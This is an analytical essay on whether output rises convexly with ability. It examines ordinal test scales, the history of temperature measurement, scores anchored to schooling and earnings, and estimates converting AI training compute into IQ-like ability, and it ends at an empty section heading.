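Some gaps in ability can be compared without an interval scale, contrary to the sceptical argument. On every scale that keeps people in the same order, the gap from the average pupil to the prodigy is larger than the gap from the good pupil to the prodigy, because the first gap contains the second. Comparing adjacent gaps requires further evidence, such as the trade-offs in the table, which show that the upper gap is larger than the lower one but not whether it is 1.1 or 10 times as large. Psychologists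 call a scale that orders both people and the gaps between them an ordered metric scale.

Such a scale gives "somewhat smarter" a partial meaning. We could say that an AI system's lead over the best human is larger than the best human's lead over the median professional, but not that it is twice as large, which the definition of superintelligence in the AI Futures forecasts requires.

Partial knowledge of the gaps can also be enough to tell whether output steepens. Output rises more steeply over the upper gap than over the lower one if

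(upper gain in output) / (lower gain in output) > (upper gap in ability) / (lower gap in ability)

Suppose the average pupil, the good pupil and the prodigy go on to write 2, 4 and 64 papers. The gains are 2 and 60, a ratio of 30. Output therefore rises more steeply at the top on any scale where the upper gap in ability is less than 30 times the lower one. The ratio of the gaps is 2 in IQ points and about 0.2 in percentiles, so output is steeper at the top on both scales, even though the upper gap is the larger one in IQ points and the smaller one in percentiles. If the three wrote 2, 4 and 8 papers instead, the gains would be 2 and 4, the same ratio as the gaps in IQ points. Output would then be a straight line in IQ points, and a slight change of scale could bend it either way.

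A natural rule is to call the claim true if it holds on every scale the evidence permits, false if it fails on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. Under this rule, very unequal output makes convexity easier to establish, because a rough limit on the ratio of the ability gaps is enough.

But the limit itself needs a defense. Suppose three pupils are at 0, 2 and 6 logits. The upper gap is twice the lower in logits, but their odds of success are 1, 7.4 and 403, so the upper gap in odds is 62 times the lower. If the pupils produce 2, 4 and 64 papers, output is convex in logits and concave in odds. Anyone who calls the claim true has to explain why odds are not an acceptable scale of ability.

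### The example of temperature

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. People could tell hotter from colder long before they had degrees, and the first instruments responded to air pressure as well as heat. Later thermometers with different liquids agreed at their fixed points but disagreed between them. Physicists then faced the same circular problem as Terman and Merrill, because they couldn't find out which liquid expanded evenly without already knowing the true temperature.

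They got out of it by correcting their instruments and their theories in turn. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Victor Regnault, a French physicist, compared thermometers of the same type with one another in the 1840s. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. If an ideal heat engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

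T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Even this achievement involved a choice between scales. In 1848 Thomson had proposed a different scale, on which a unit of heat descending by one degree yields the same work in an ideal engine at any temperature. That scale turned out to be the logarithm of the one physicists now use. Both rest on the same theory, and physicists kept the later one because it agrees closely with air thermometers and makes many laws simpler. If psychologists ever develop a comparable theory of ability, they may have to choose between θ and ξ in the same way.

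Akbay argues that intelligence research went through a similar process of self-correction but did not progress, because it had no independent check. Test makers compared scores with teachers' judgments and school grades, which reflect much the same skills as the tests. Terman and Merrill judged their revision by its agreement with the earlier version. David Wechsler criticized this circularity but then relied on the same kinds of evidence. Physicists, by contrast, could find fault with mercury thermometers because nobody defines temperature as what a mercury thermometer shows.

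Akbay sees some promise in brain research, but so far it has not supplied a unit of ability. In a 1988 imaging study, people with higher scores on a reasoning test showed less brain activity while taking it. But a 2013 study found that on more difficult tasks, people with high IQs showed more activity in the brain networks the task required. Researchers also tend to judge such measures by how well they match test scores, so using them to set the scale for those scores would again be circular.

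This history does not show that a true scale of ability is impossible. More than a century passed between the first reliable thermometers and Thomson's definition, and a sceptic in 1750 could have argued that degrees of heat were only a convention. But the early thermometers already agreed about a good deal. For example, body heat was closer to the freezing point of water than to its boiling point on both mercury and alcohol thermometers. The scales now used for ability differ even on whether a good pupil is closer to an average one or to a prodigy. To make progress as physicists did, psychologists would need to find regularities outside the tests that become simpler on one spacing of ability than on others. The obvious place to look is in what ability produces, such as years of schooling or earnings.

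## Ability measured by what it produces

Economists often use later outcomes to define equal steps in ability, a method called anchoring. *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2013) uses years of schooling as the outcome. Researchers test children, follow them until they finish their education, and replace each test score with the average years of schooling completed by the children who got that score. If children who scored 11 completed 10.6 years on average, and those who scored 12 completed 10.8, their new scores are 10.6 and 10.8. Two gaps in ability are equal on this scale when they correspond to the same difference in average schooling.

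The spacing of the test scores doesn't affect the result, because squaring every score, for example, would leave the same children in the same groups, with the same average schooling. But anchoring preserves the order of the scores only if average schooling rises with each step in score. It may not when few children share a score, because the averages then vary by chance. Bond and Lang had roughly 1,500 children for most combinations of test and grade, spread over a percentile scale, so their averages are imprecise.

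### An output plotted against itself

As shown earlier, relabeling ability can straighten any rising output curve, and anchoring ability to that output always does so. If people with test scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 write 2, 3, 5 and 9 papers on average, their abilities anchored to papers are 2, 3, 5 and 9. Each additional unit of ability then brings exactly one more paper, by definition. If they had written 2, 6, 8 and 9 papers, a concave curve in the original scores, the anchored curve would be the same straight line. Data on papers therefore can't test whether papers are convex in ability on this scale.

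Anchoring ability to the logarithm of an output makes the average output convex in ability by construction, as long as the log output is about equally spread out at every score. Economists often anchor ability to log earnings.

### One outcome as the ruler for another

The question becomes meaningful again if we anchor the scale of ability to one outcome and use that scale to study another. The table gives invented averages for people at four IQ scores.

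| IQ | Years of schooling | Patents per 1,000 people | Extra patents per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 11 | 1 | |
| 100 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 115 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| 130 | 17 | 24 | 5 |

Patents are convex relative to schooling here, because each extra year of schooling goes with a larger increase in patents than the last. Convexity in IQ doesn't guarantee this. If the four groups had 1, 5, 12 and 21 patents, the gains from one group to the next would be 4, 7 and 9, so patents would be convex in IQ. But the gains per extra year of schooling would be 4, 3.5 and 3, so patents would be concave relative to schooling.

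In general, let f(x) be average patents and g(x) average schooling at test score x, both rising with x. The slope of patents against schooling is

f′(x)/g′(x)

and patents are convex relative to schooling if this ratio rises with x. Relabeling the scores divides both slopes by the same factor, which cancels. The claim is therefore true or false regardless of how the test makers spaced their scores. It also has a direction. If patents are convex relative to schooling, schooling is concave relative to patents.

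The comparison still depends on the test, because it uses averages among people with the same score. It differs from counting patents among people who completed 17 years of schooling, some of whom stayed in school because their parents could pay.

*Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality* (Nielsen 2019) provides real curves of this kind, using a survey of Americans who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979 and took the math and reading parts of a military entrance test. The chance of completing college is convex in the published test score. It hardly changes among low scorers, few of whom are close to finishing college, and climbs among high scorers. The chance of completing high school is concave, because it climbs among low scorers and levels off higher up. Average log wages at age 30 are close to linear in the score, so wages themselves are convex in it.

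These shapes imply comparisons that hold for any spacing of the test scores. College completion is convex relative to high school completion, because its slope rises with test scores while the slope of high school completion falls. Log wages are convex relative to high school completion but concave relative to college completion. The people, the test and the wages are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which outcome we use to measure ability.

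Some of this curvature arises because the outcomes used to measure ability have ceilings. About 89% of the sample finished high school, so the completion rate has little room to rise among high scorers, and almost any outcome that keeps improving among them will look convex against it. Years of schooling have a similar but looser limit, because few people study beyond a doctorate. If patents turned out to be convex relative to schooling only among people who had nearly all reached that limit, the convexity would reflect the limits of university education more than differences among inventors.

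### How far a change of spacing can go

Bond and Lang turned to anchoring after finding that a well-known result depended on the spacing of test scores. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2013) illustrates the problem with a test of three skills that everyone learns in the same order. Each skill adds one point, so the possible scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3 whatever the skills are. If the skills are reciting the alphabet, recognizing letters and reading, the step from 2 to 3 seems the most valuable. If they are reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin, the step from 0 to 1 seems the most valuable.

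Bond and Lang examined the finding that the gap in reading scores between white and Black children in the United States widens during the first years of school. Researchers usually measure this gap as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in the grade. Bond and Lang searched by computer for order-preserving rescalings of the scores that make the gap grow as little or as much as possible between kindergarten and third grade. Their data came from the CNLSY, which follows the children of women in an older survey, and the ECLS-K, which follows a national sample of children who entered kindergarten in 1998.

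| Scale | CNLSY, kindergarten | CNLSY, third grade | ECLS-K, kindergarten | ECLS-K, third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Best prediction of a later test | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

In the CNLSY, rescaling turns a gap that more than doubles into one that nearly vanishes. In the ECLS-K, where Bond and Lang allowed only smooth rescalings, rescaling removes most of the gap's growth but does not reverse it.

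The extreme scales for the CNLSY are hard to believe. They are nearly flat except for one or two large jumps, as if children differed only in whether they had passed a few milestones. The last row gives more reason to doubt the published scores. Bond and Lang chose those scales because they maximize the correlation between an earlier test and a later one, which is a reasonable criterion, and the gap in the CNLSY still shrinks slightly. However, the new scale raised the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.35. It also provides little information about the best readers in third grade, since 18% of third graders scored above every kindergartner.

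Yi Chang (2021), in *Test scores’ robustness to scaling*, identifies a flaw in the search. The original program standardized the rescaled scores separately in each period, which can artificially enlarge or shrink a gap, so Yi Chang's version standardizes both periods together. The basic concern applies with either method. Nielsen, in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, warns that researchers who treat test scores as an interval scale may get even the sign of a gap wrong.

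### Noise in the scores

Anchoring to schooling removes the freedom to choose a spacing, but it makes the scale sensitive to luck. If test scores were pure noise, children with every score would complete the same schooling on average, and the anchored scale would shrink to a single point. Real tests shrink it partway. Suppose a child's score τ is the child's ability A, already expressed in expected years of schooling, plus an error, and that both follow bell curves. The average ability of children with score τ is

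βτ + (1 − β)Ā, where β = var(A) / (var(A) + var(error))

and Ā is the average ability of all children. This shrinkage is right for predicting one child's schooling, because a very high score probably owes something to luck. It is wrong for comparing large groups, because luck averages out within each group. The anchored gap between two groups is then only β times the true gap.

Bond and Lang estimate β using an earlier test, usually from two years before. If luck on the two tests is unrelated, whatever the scores have in common reflects ability. Bond and Lang then divide the anchored gap by β. The table shows the gap between white and Black children in the CNLSY, in years of expected schooling.

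| Test | Kindergarten | Seventh grade |
|---|---|---|
| Math, uncorrected | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Math, corrected | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Word reading, uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Word reading, corrected | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The uncorrected gaps grow because tests are noisier for five-year-olds than for twelve-year-olds, so anchoring shrinks the early gaps more. The growth disappears after correction, but the kindergarten estimates are rough (the 95% confidence interval for math runs from 0.65 to 2.07 years), so modest growth remains possible. The final version of the paper, Bond and Lang (2018), also finds that the corrected racial gap does not change as children age, and that socioeconomic differences explain most or all of it.

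Noise in test scores also lowers their correlation with output and makes output look less convex in the score, as in the earlier lognormal model. Suppose ability, A, has a standard deviation of 1, and people with ability A average 13 + 2A years of schooling and an output of e^A. With a perfect test, each additional standard deviation of score multiplies average output by 2.72 and adds 2 years of schooling. If half the variance of the scores is error, each standard deviation multiplies average output by only 2.03 and adds 1.41 years.

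Test noise distorts the relationship less when output is compared with schooling. On both tests, average output rises 1.65-fold with each extra year of average schooling, because the noise weakens both outcomes equally. The effects cancel exactly here because schooling is linear in ability. The noisy test still covers a shorter stretch of the curve. People who score three standard deviations above the mean average 19 years of schooling on the perfect test and 17.2 on the noisy one.

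Researchers who rely on test publishers' figures for measurement error may correct for too little of it. Boyd and colleagues (2012) estimated that the total measurement error in New York City's math and English tests was more than twice what the publisher reported.

### Anchoring single questions

A total score doesn't show which questions a person answered correctly, and some questions predict later outcomes much better than others. Nielsen's 2019 paper therefore anchors 105 individual math and reading questions to a later outcome. It weights each one by how much a correct answer raises the predicted outcome when the other answers stay the same. It measures a person's ability as the outcome predicted from all their answers.

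This changes the order of people as well as the spacing between them, so the new scale is not a monotone rescaling of the old one. Two people with the same total score can have very different predicted wages, and it is not uncommon for someone's rank to move by 10 to 20 percentile points or more. If output is convex on one scale and concave on the other, the reason may be that the two scales rank people differently.

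Nielsen (2023), in *The Variance of Achievement Increases During Childhood*, applies the method to children in the CNLSY, who face the same set of questions at every age. Researchers usually standardize scores within each grade, which assumes that a standard deviation is the same amount of achievement at 5 as at 13. On the anchored scales, after correction for noise, the standard deviation grows by 50% to 400% from kindergarten to eighth grade. It rises from about 0.06 to 0.18 in log income at age 25, from about 0.02 to 0.11 in log hourly wages, and by about half in years of schooling or the chance of completing college.

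The growth in these figures also means that older children's abilities predict adult outcomes better. Anchored ability is an average outcome, so its standard deviation equals the standard deviation of the outcome times the correlation between ability and the outcome. The adult outcomes are the same for the kindergarten and eighth-grade tests, so the correlation must have risen. Log income at 25 has a standard deviation of 0.97 in these data, which implies that its correlation with ability rises from roughly 0.06 to 0.19. We should expect some of this rise, because an eighth grader has fewer years ahead in which unforeseen events can intervene. The children may also be becoming more different in some quantity that exists independently of the forecast, but we can't tell from the anchored scale.

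The change in units still affects practical conclusions. Nielsen reanalyzed a study of how family income affects children's math achievement. The estimated effect of an extra $1,000 a year, measured in standard deviations, was larger for children under 12 (0.12) than for older children (0.08). But it was smaller for the younger children when measured as a change in the predicted chance of completing college (0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.7). All four estimates are imprecise.

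Researchers who anchor scores to the same outcome in the same survey can still reach different results. Bond and Lang found that the gap between white and Black children in expected years of schooling did not grow, while Nielsen found that it grew by 78% between kindergarten and eighth grade. They may differ because they separate ability from noise in different ways. Nielsen compares the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions of a single test, whereas Bond and Lang compare tests from different years. Nielsen notes that a skill that predicts outcomes but shows up in only one year's test counts as ability in the first method and as noise in the second. If young children have many such skills, Bond and Lang's correction will enlarge the early gaps more. Results also depend on whether researchers anchor whole scores or single questions. When Nielsen anchored whole scores to log income, the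 spread of achievement showed no clear trend.

### Which outcome, whose and when

Different outcomes depend on different skills. In the 2019 data, how well a question predicts college completion is essentially unrelated to how well it predicts high school completion. Harder questions tend to predict college completion, while easier ones tend to predict wages and lifetime earnings. The gap between white and Black test takers in math, about one standard deviation in the published scores, is larger on a scale anchored to wages and smaller on one anchored to college completion. Anyone who wants a single scale for general ability would have to choose which outcome counts, or how to weight several.

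The answer also depends on whose outcomes set the scale. Women scored higher than men in reading when Nielsen estimated the value of each question from white men's wages, but men scored higher when he used everyone's wages. Women in the sample earned much less than men, so the scale based on everyone's wages gives more weight to questions that men tend to answer correctly. That scale therefore counts a difference in pay, whatever its cause, as a difference in reading.

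Bond and Lang describe an extreme version of this problem. Suppose that only the quality of a child's schools determines how long the child stays in education, and that children who start at good schools remain at good schools. Kindergarten scores would then predict final schooling perfectly, and the anchored scale would count school quality as the child's ability. An anchored score includes everything that the test score predicts, not only what ability causes.

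Time and place matter for the same reason. Nielsen (2025), in *The Income–Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality*, studies how the achievement gap between young people from rich and poor households changed between 1980 and 1997. Methods that use only the order of scores show that the reading gap narrowed. To measure by how much, he values the scores using the outcomes of the 1980 cohort, and concludes that the changes in achievement were worth $30,000 to $50,000 in lifetime income. The labor market could pay a later cohort differently for the same test answers, which would change the estimate.

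The largest study of this kind, *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question* (Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez, 2026), links more than 3,500 test questions to earnings in Texas. It uses about a billion answers that schoolchildren gave between 1996 and 2002, and their earnings at about age 25. Gaps between white students and Black or Hispanic students were about 45% larger on the earnings scale than on the conventional one. The exact age at which earnings were measured seems to matter little, since the ranking of questions by raw earnings differences was almost the same at 25 and 30.

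They also matched the questions to a list of more than 600 school skills. The mathematics skills that best predicted earnings were mostly procedural, such as applying a formula in several steps, and tended to be ones that technology could already automate in about 2010. Wages for such skills could fall as machines take over more of the work. People who are good at procedures would then move down a newly estimated scale, even though they could solve the same problems as before.

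## Ability measured by computing power

Unlike scales anchored to schooling or earnings, computing power doesn't shift with the labor market and isn't limited to people who study or draw wages. Developers train an AI model by running calculations over large amounts of data, and the model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is a ratio quantity, because zero means no training and 2 × 10²⁵ operations are twice as many as 10²⁵. The count doesn't refer to people, so the scale continues past the best human without using imaginary Earths.

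Developers can also buy compute, so we can ask what the next dollar of it adds. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Why raw compute misleads

Compute measures what a developer puts into a model, and some developers use it much better than others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*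 (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single training run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and generating training data.

Raw compute may therefore not even rank models correctly by ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4, which had more training data than any earlier model. Evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

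Even the count of operations is somewhat ambiguous. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The speed usually doubles, but on Nvidia's Rubin chips it increases 4.4-fold, so 10²⁶ operations can correspond to quite different amounts of hardware. He also notes that a statement about most Claude models doesn't rule out that the strongest ones used more operations.

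### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts for improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method needs a quarter as many operations as an older one, a run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Estimates of this correction differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard figure of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes improvements made after the main training run, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests about 4.5-fold a year on practical tasks such as software engineering. If a developer trains two models two years apart with the same number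 of operations, the later one has 9 times the effective compute at the lowest of these rates and 3,600 times at the highest. The observed improvement in ability is the same whichever rate is used, so a higher estimate of algorithmic progress implies a smaller gain in ability per tenfold increase in effective compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over the period, or less than twofold a year. This rate may be so low partly because some improvements raise efficiency more in larger runs.

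Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem using made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model's network for each piece of text. In his example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives estimates from experiments for the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design, was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the size of the training runs it was introduced for in 2017 gives an advantage of about 91-fold.

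Measuring ability by effective compute instead of raw compute can change whether output is convex. Suppose we measure a Transformer's effective compute as the compute an LSTM would need to match it. When the Transformer's raw compute rises 100-fold, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, its effective compute rises about 470-fold, because its advantage over the LSTM also grows. If output rises as the 0.8th power of effective compute, it rises as roughly the 1.07th power of raw compute, so it is concave in effective compute and slightly convex in raw compute. Effective compute is a ratio quantity once we choose a baseline method, but the spacing between models can depend on which baseline we choose.

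### Exchange rates between compute and IQ

To compare a curve in IQ with a curve in compute, we need to know how much ability a tenfold increase in compute adds. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research proposes that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises ability by 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast. He describes the 1.2 as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". A developer could choose a different mix, such as fewer copies of a more able system.

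The estimate is based mainly on exam scores. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 in AP calculus, and he estimates the typical gap at about one standard deviation. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, which implies a gain of about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase. Successive OpenAI reasoning models made similar gains, which suggest the same rate, since OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1.

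Two other comparisons give higher rates. In one, a training run of the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from the level of roughly the 1,000th-best player to beyond the best between its 15th and 40th hours. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with less than three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt gives this rate less weight because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and because earlier Go programs seem to have moved through the human range more slowly.

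The other comparison uses brain size. One standard deviation of brain size is about 12% of volume and is associated with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 successive increases of 12%, so it would add about 6 standard deviations of IQ. A larger model also needs more data, so if a brain ten times as large corresponds to 100 times the training compute, each tenfold increase in compute would add about 3 standard deviations.

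Another method compares how quickly success on single tasks rises with compute and with IQ. AI models typically go from solving 10% of a benchmark to solving 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold, though the increase needed ranges from about threefold to a hundredfold. People's success rate on a single IQ question typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Equating the two makes a tenfold increase in compute equivalent to 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations. Both estimates are rough, and a range of 25 to 100 points is plausible.

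Whole IQ tests suggest a smaller gain per tenfold increase in compute. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project found that AI scores rose by 15 to 20 points a year from early 2024 to mid-2026 on questions kept offline so that models could not have trained on them. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, this is also the gain per tenfold increase, and it is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations (18 points). But some questions are much easier for AI models than for people, and others are much harder. The models' total score therefore rises more slowly than their success on a typical question, so the whole-test estimate may be too low.

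### An estimate from neurons

tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, uses the number of neurons in the cortex, which has a standard deviation of up to 17% of the mean. Differences in brain volume, a rough proxy for neuron count, explain perhaps 5% of the variance in intelligence test scores. If neuron count had to explain all of it, its standard deviation would need to be √(1/0.05), or 4.5, times as large, which makes it 76%. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the median and would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 6, times the median number of effective neurons.

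A Transformer with 6 times as many parameters needs about 36 times the compute to train well. The distance from the median person to the rarest genius would then be about 1.5 tenfold increases in compute, and each tenfold increase would correspond to an average of 4.2 standard deviations, or 63 IQ points.

In this model, however, each standard deviation above the median multiplies the compute by less than the one before, because effective neurons increase by the same number each time. The first multiplies it by 3.1 and the last by only 1.3. The model breaks down soon below the median, because someone with an IQ of 80 would have no effective neurons.

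A commenter, Raphael Roche, objects that training can take a network from no ability to a great deal without changing its neuron count, so most differences between people probably lie in how their neurons are connected. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* raises the related question of why people differ so widely in ability, given that human brains differ less than twofold in volume and AI performance improves slowly as models grow. One possible explanation is that harmful mutations disrupt thinking without making the brain smaller. An exchange rate based on human differences would then measure how much these mutations reduce ability, and would be a poor guide to what a developer gains from a larger model.

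Another explanation in the same essay is that human ability may lie in a range where each small improvement makes many more tasks solvable. If the number of solvable tasks grows exponentially with performance, and performance grows with the logarithm of model size, then the number of solvable tasks grows linearly with model size.

### Whether the logarithm is the natural scale

The exchange rates all convert standard deviations into tenfold increases in compute, which matches IQ to the logarithm of compute. The argument for this starts from benchmark success rates, which follow symmetric S-shaped curves of roughly similar width when plotted against log compute. Against compute itself, the curves are lopsided, and they are wider for harder benchmarks. The logarithm therefore gives the simpler description, and its curves resemble the logistic curves that item response theory fits to human answers.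 IQ is also almost linearly related to the ability scores from that theory between about IQ 70 and 145. If raising success from 10% to 90% takes a constant number of IQ points for people and a constant factor of compute for models, IQ should be roughly linear in the logarithm of compute.

The mathematics shows how much of this depends on the choice of curve. When success rises from 10% to 90%, the odds of success rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. If this takes one tenfold step of compute, and the curve is logistic in log compute, the odds are proportional to C^1.91, where C is compute. The success rate is then

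P = C^1.91 / (C^1.91 + B)

where B is larger for harder benchmarks. Against log C, this curve is convex until the success rate reaches 50%. Against C, it is convex only until 24%. If the climb takes two tenfold steps, the exponent falls to 0.95 and the curve is concave in C throughout. For either exponent, switching the axis from log C to C leaves every predicted success rate unchanged. This is the earlier choice between θ and ξ again, with log compute in the place of θ.

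Simplicity doesn't clearly favor the logarithm either. A harder benchmark has the same curve, shifted to the right on the log scale or stretched by a constant factor on the plain scale, and both rules are simple.

The shape of these curves may depend heavily on how people design benchmarks. Benchmark makers choose tasks so that models pass some and fail others, and they rarely publish a benchmark that models have already mastered. Success on such a benchmark starts low and must level off near 100%, however ability grows. Analysts also often plot success against date. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a curve that is symmetric in time is also symmetric in log compute, so the plot does not test the effect of compute separately.

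The agreement between the two kinds of IQ score is weak evidence too, because both are often constructed to follow a bell curve. Neither score involves measuring compute in people. The logarithm is a convenient scale for AI progress, but these arguments do not show that equal steps on it are equal steps in ability.

### From standard deviations to a power of compute

Whatever its status, a constant exchange rate lets us translate one curve into the other. Suppose each standard deviation of ability multiplies output by m, and each tenfold step of compute adds s standard deviations. Let z be ability in standard deviations, measured from the level that a baseline amount of compute C₀ produces, where output is y₀. Then

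y = y₀ × m^z and z = s · log₁₀(C/C₀)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = y₀ × m^(s · log₁₀(C/C₀)) = y₀ × (C/C₀)^k, where k = s · log₁₀m

Output is therefore a power of compute. The second derivative of C^k is k(k − 1)C^(k−2), which is positive when k is greater than 1 and negative when k is between 0 and 1. So output is convex in compute only if

m > 10^(1/s)

The right-hand side is the factor by which compute must grow to raise ability by one standard deviation. Output is convex in compute if that increase in ability multiplies output by more than this factor, but it is convex in IQ whenever m is greater than 1.

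The table gives this threshold for different exchange rates, and the power k for three values of m. Two of the m values come from the earlier lognormal example, where m was 2.7 if ability explained all of output and 1.35 if the correlation was 0.3.

| Ability per tenfold step of compute | m needed for convexity in compute | k if m = 1.35 | k if m = 2 | k if m = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points) | 6.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
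| 25 IQ points | 4.0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 50 IQ points | 2.0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 100 IQ points | 1.4 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

If m = 2 and s = 1.2, output doubles with each standard deviation, so it is convex in IQ. For the same systems, the same output is strongly concave in compute, with k = 0.36. A system with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute produces 1, 2.3, 5.3 and 12.1 units of output. Each tenfold increase in compute adds more output than the last, but the average gain per extra unit of compute falls from 0.14 to 0.03 and then to 0.008.

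If IQ rises 50 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and output still doubles every 15 points, output is almost exactly proportional to compute. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 tenfold increases in compute, and output would double 60 times, which is also about 18 tenfold increases. Slow growth in IQ therefore doesn't imply that extra compute soon adds almost nothing to output.

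The values of m and s must refer to the same standard deviation. Greenblatt mostly uses standard deviations within a profession, and one standard deviation among research scientists may be a much smaller difference in ability than one among all adults. Combining his s with an m estimated from the general population would therefore be a mistake.

The result also assumes that m and s stay constant. If output follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and depends only on ability, m rises towards the top. With s = 1.2, output is concave in compute through the middle of the range and convex from about three standard deviations above the median. In tickybob's neuron model, s also rises with ability. If output doubles with each standard deviation in this model, output is convex in compute for anyone with more than 1.2 times the median person's compute.

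Greenblatt's tenfold step also brings three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, which together do 3.75 times as much work. If the copies' work adds up, total output with m = 2 rises by a factor of 2.3 × 3.75 ≈ 8.6 per tenfold step. That makes k about 0.94, so total output is almost linear in compute, and it becomes convex if m exceeds about 2.3. For tasks that depend on one very able mind, the extra copies add little and k stays near 0.36.

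### Choosing the scale for a decision

An employer comparing applicants needs to know how output changes with test scores. If output doubles with each standard deviation, the step from IQ 130 to 145 adds four times as much output as the step from 100 to 115. The amount of computing power equivalent to either step doesn't affect the employer's choice.

A developer planning a training run pays for operations, so the useful curve relates output to raw compute, with the algorithms held fixed. With k = 0.36, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 1.3 units of output, and the next 9 units of compute add only 0.6. Buying more compute can still be worthwhile, even far along a concave curve, if the added output is worth more than the compute costs.

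For a customer, the cost of running the model matters more. Greenblatt estimates that a model with ten times the training compute costs about three times as much to run. If s = 1.2 and m = 2, output per copy rises roughly as running cost to the power 0.7. Output is still concave in running cost, but much less so than in training compute.

The returns to compute also depend on which other inputs the buyer increases. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of AI software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is what researchers use for experiments, not for training the final model. Doubling this compute alone raises the pace by 37%, while doubling labor as well doubles it. The pace is therefore concave in compute when a company buys only compute, and linear when it also expands labor in proportion.

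Forecasters usually want to know what will happen by a certain date. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, log compute rises linearly with time. With m = 2 and s = 1.2, output per system then rises 2.3-fold each year, so it is convex in time even though it is concave in compute. If growth in compute slows, output can stop accelerating even if the relation between output and ability stays the same.

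Regulators need a quantity they can check, which favors raw compute. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. By Kaplan's figures, this threshold misses many of the most capable models. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵, but any fixed number of operations will correspond to more ability as algorithms improve. A threshold in effective compute would avoid this, but regulators would first have to test how capable the models are.

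## Capability indexes and time horizons for AI systems

Two widely used charts of AI progress track what models can do rather than the compute that went into them. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into an index, and the best models' scores on this index have risen in a roughly straight line. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, and that length has grown exponentially. The two charts cover many of the same models.

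### The Epoch Capabilities Index

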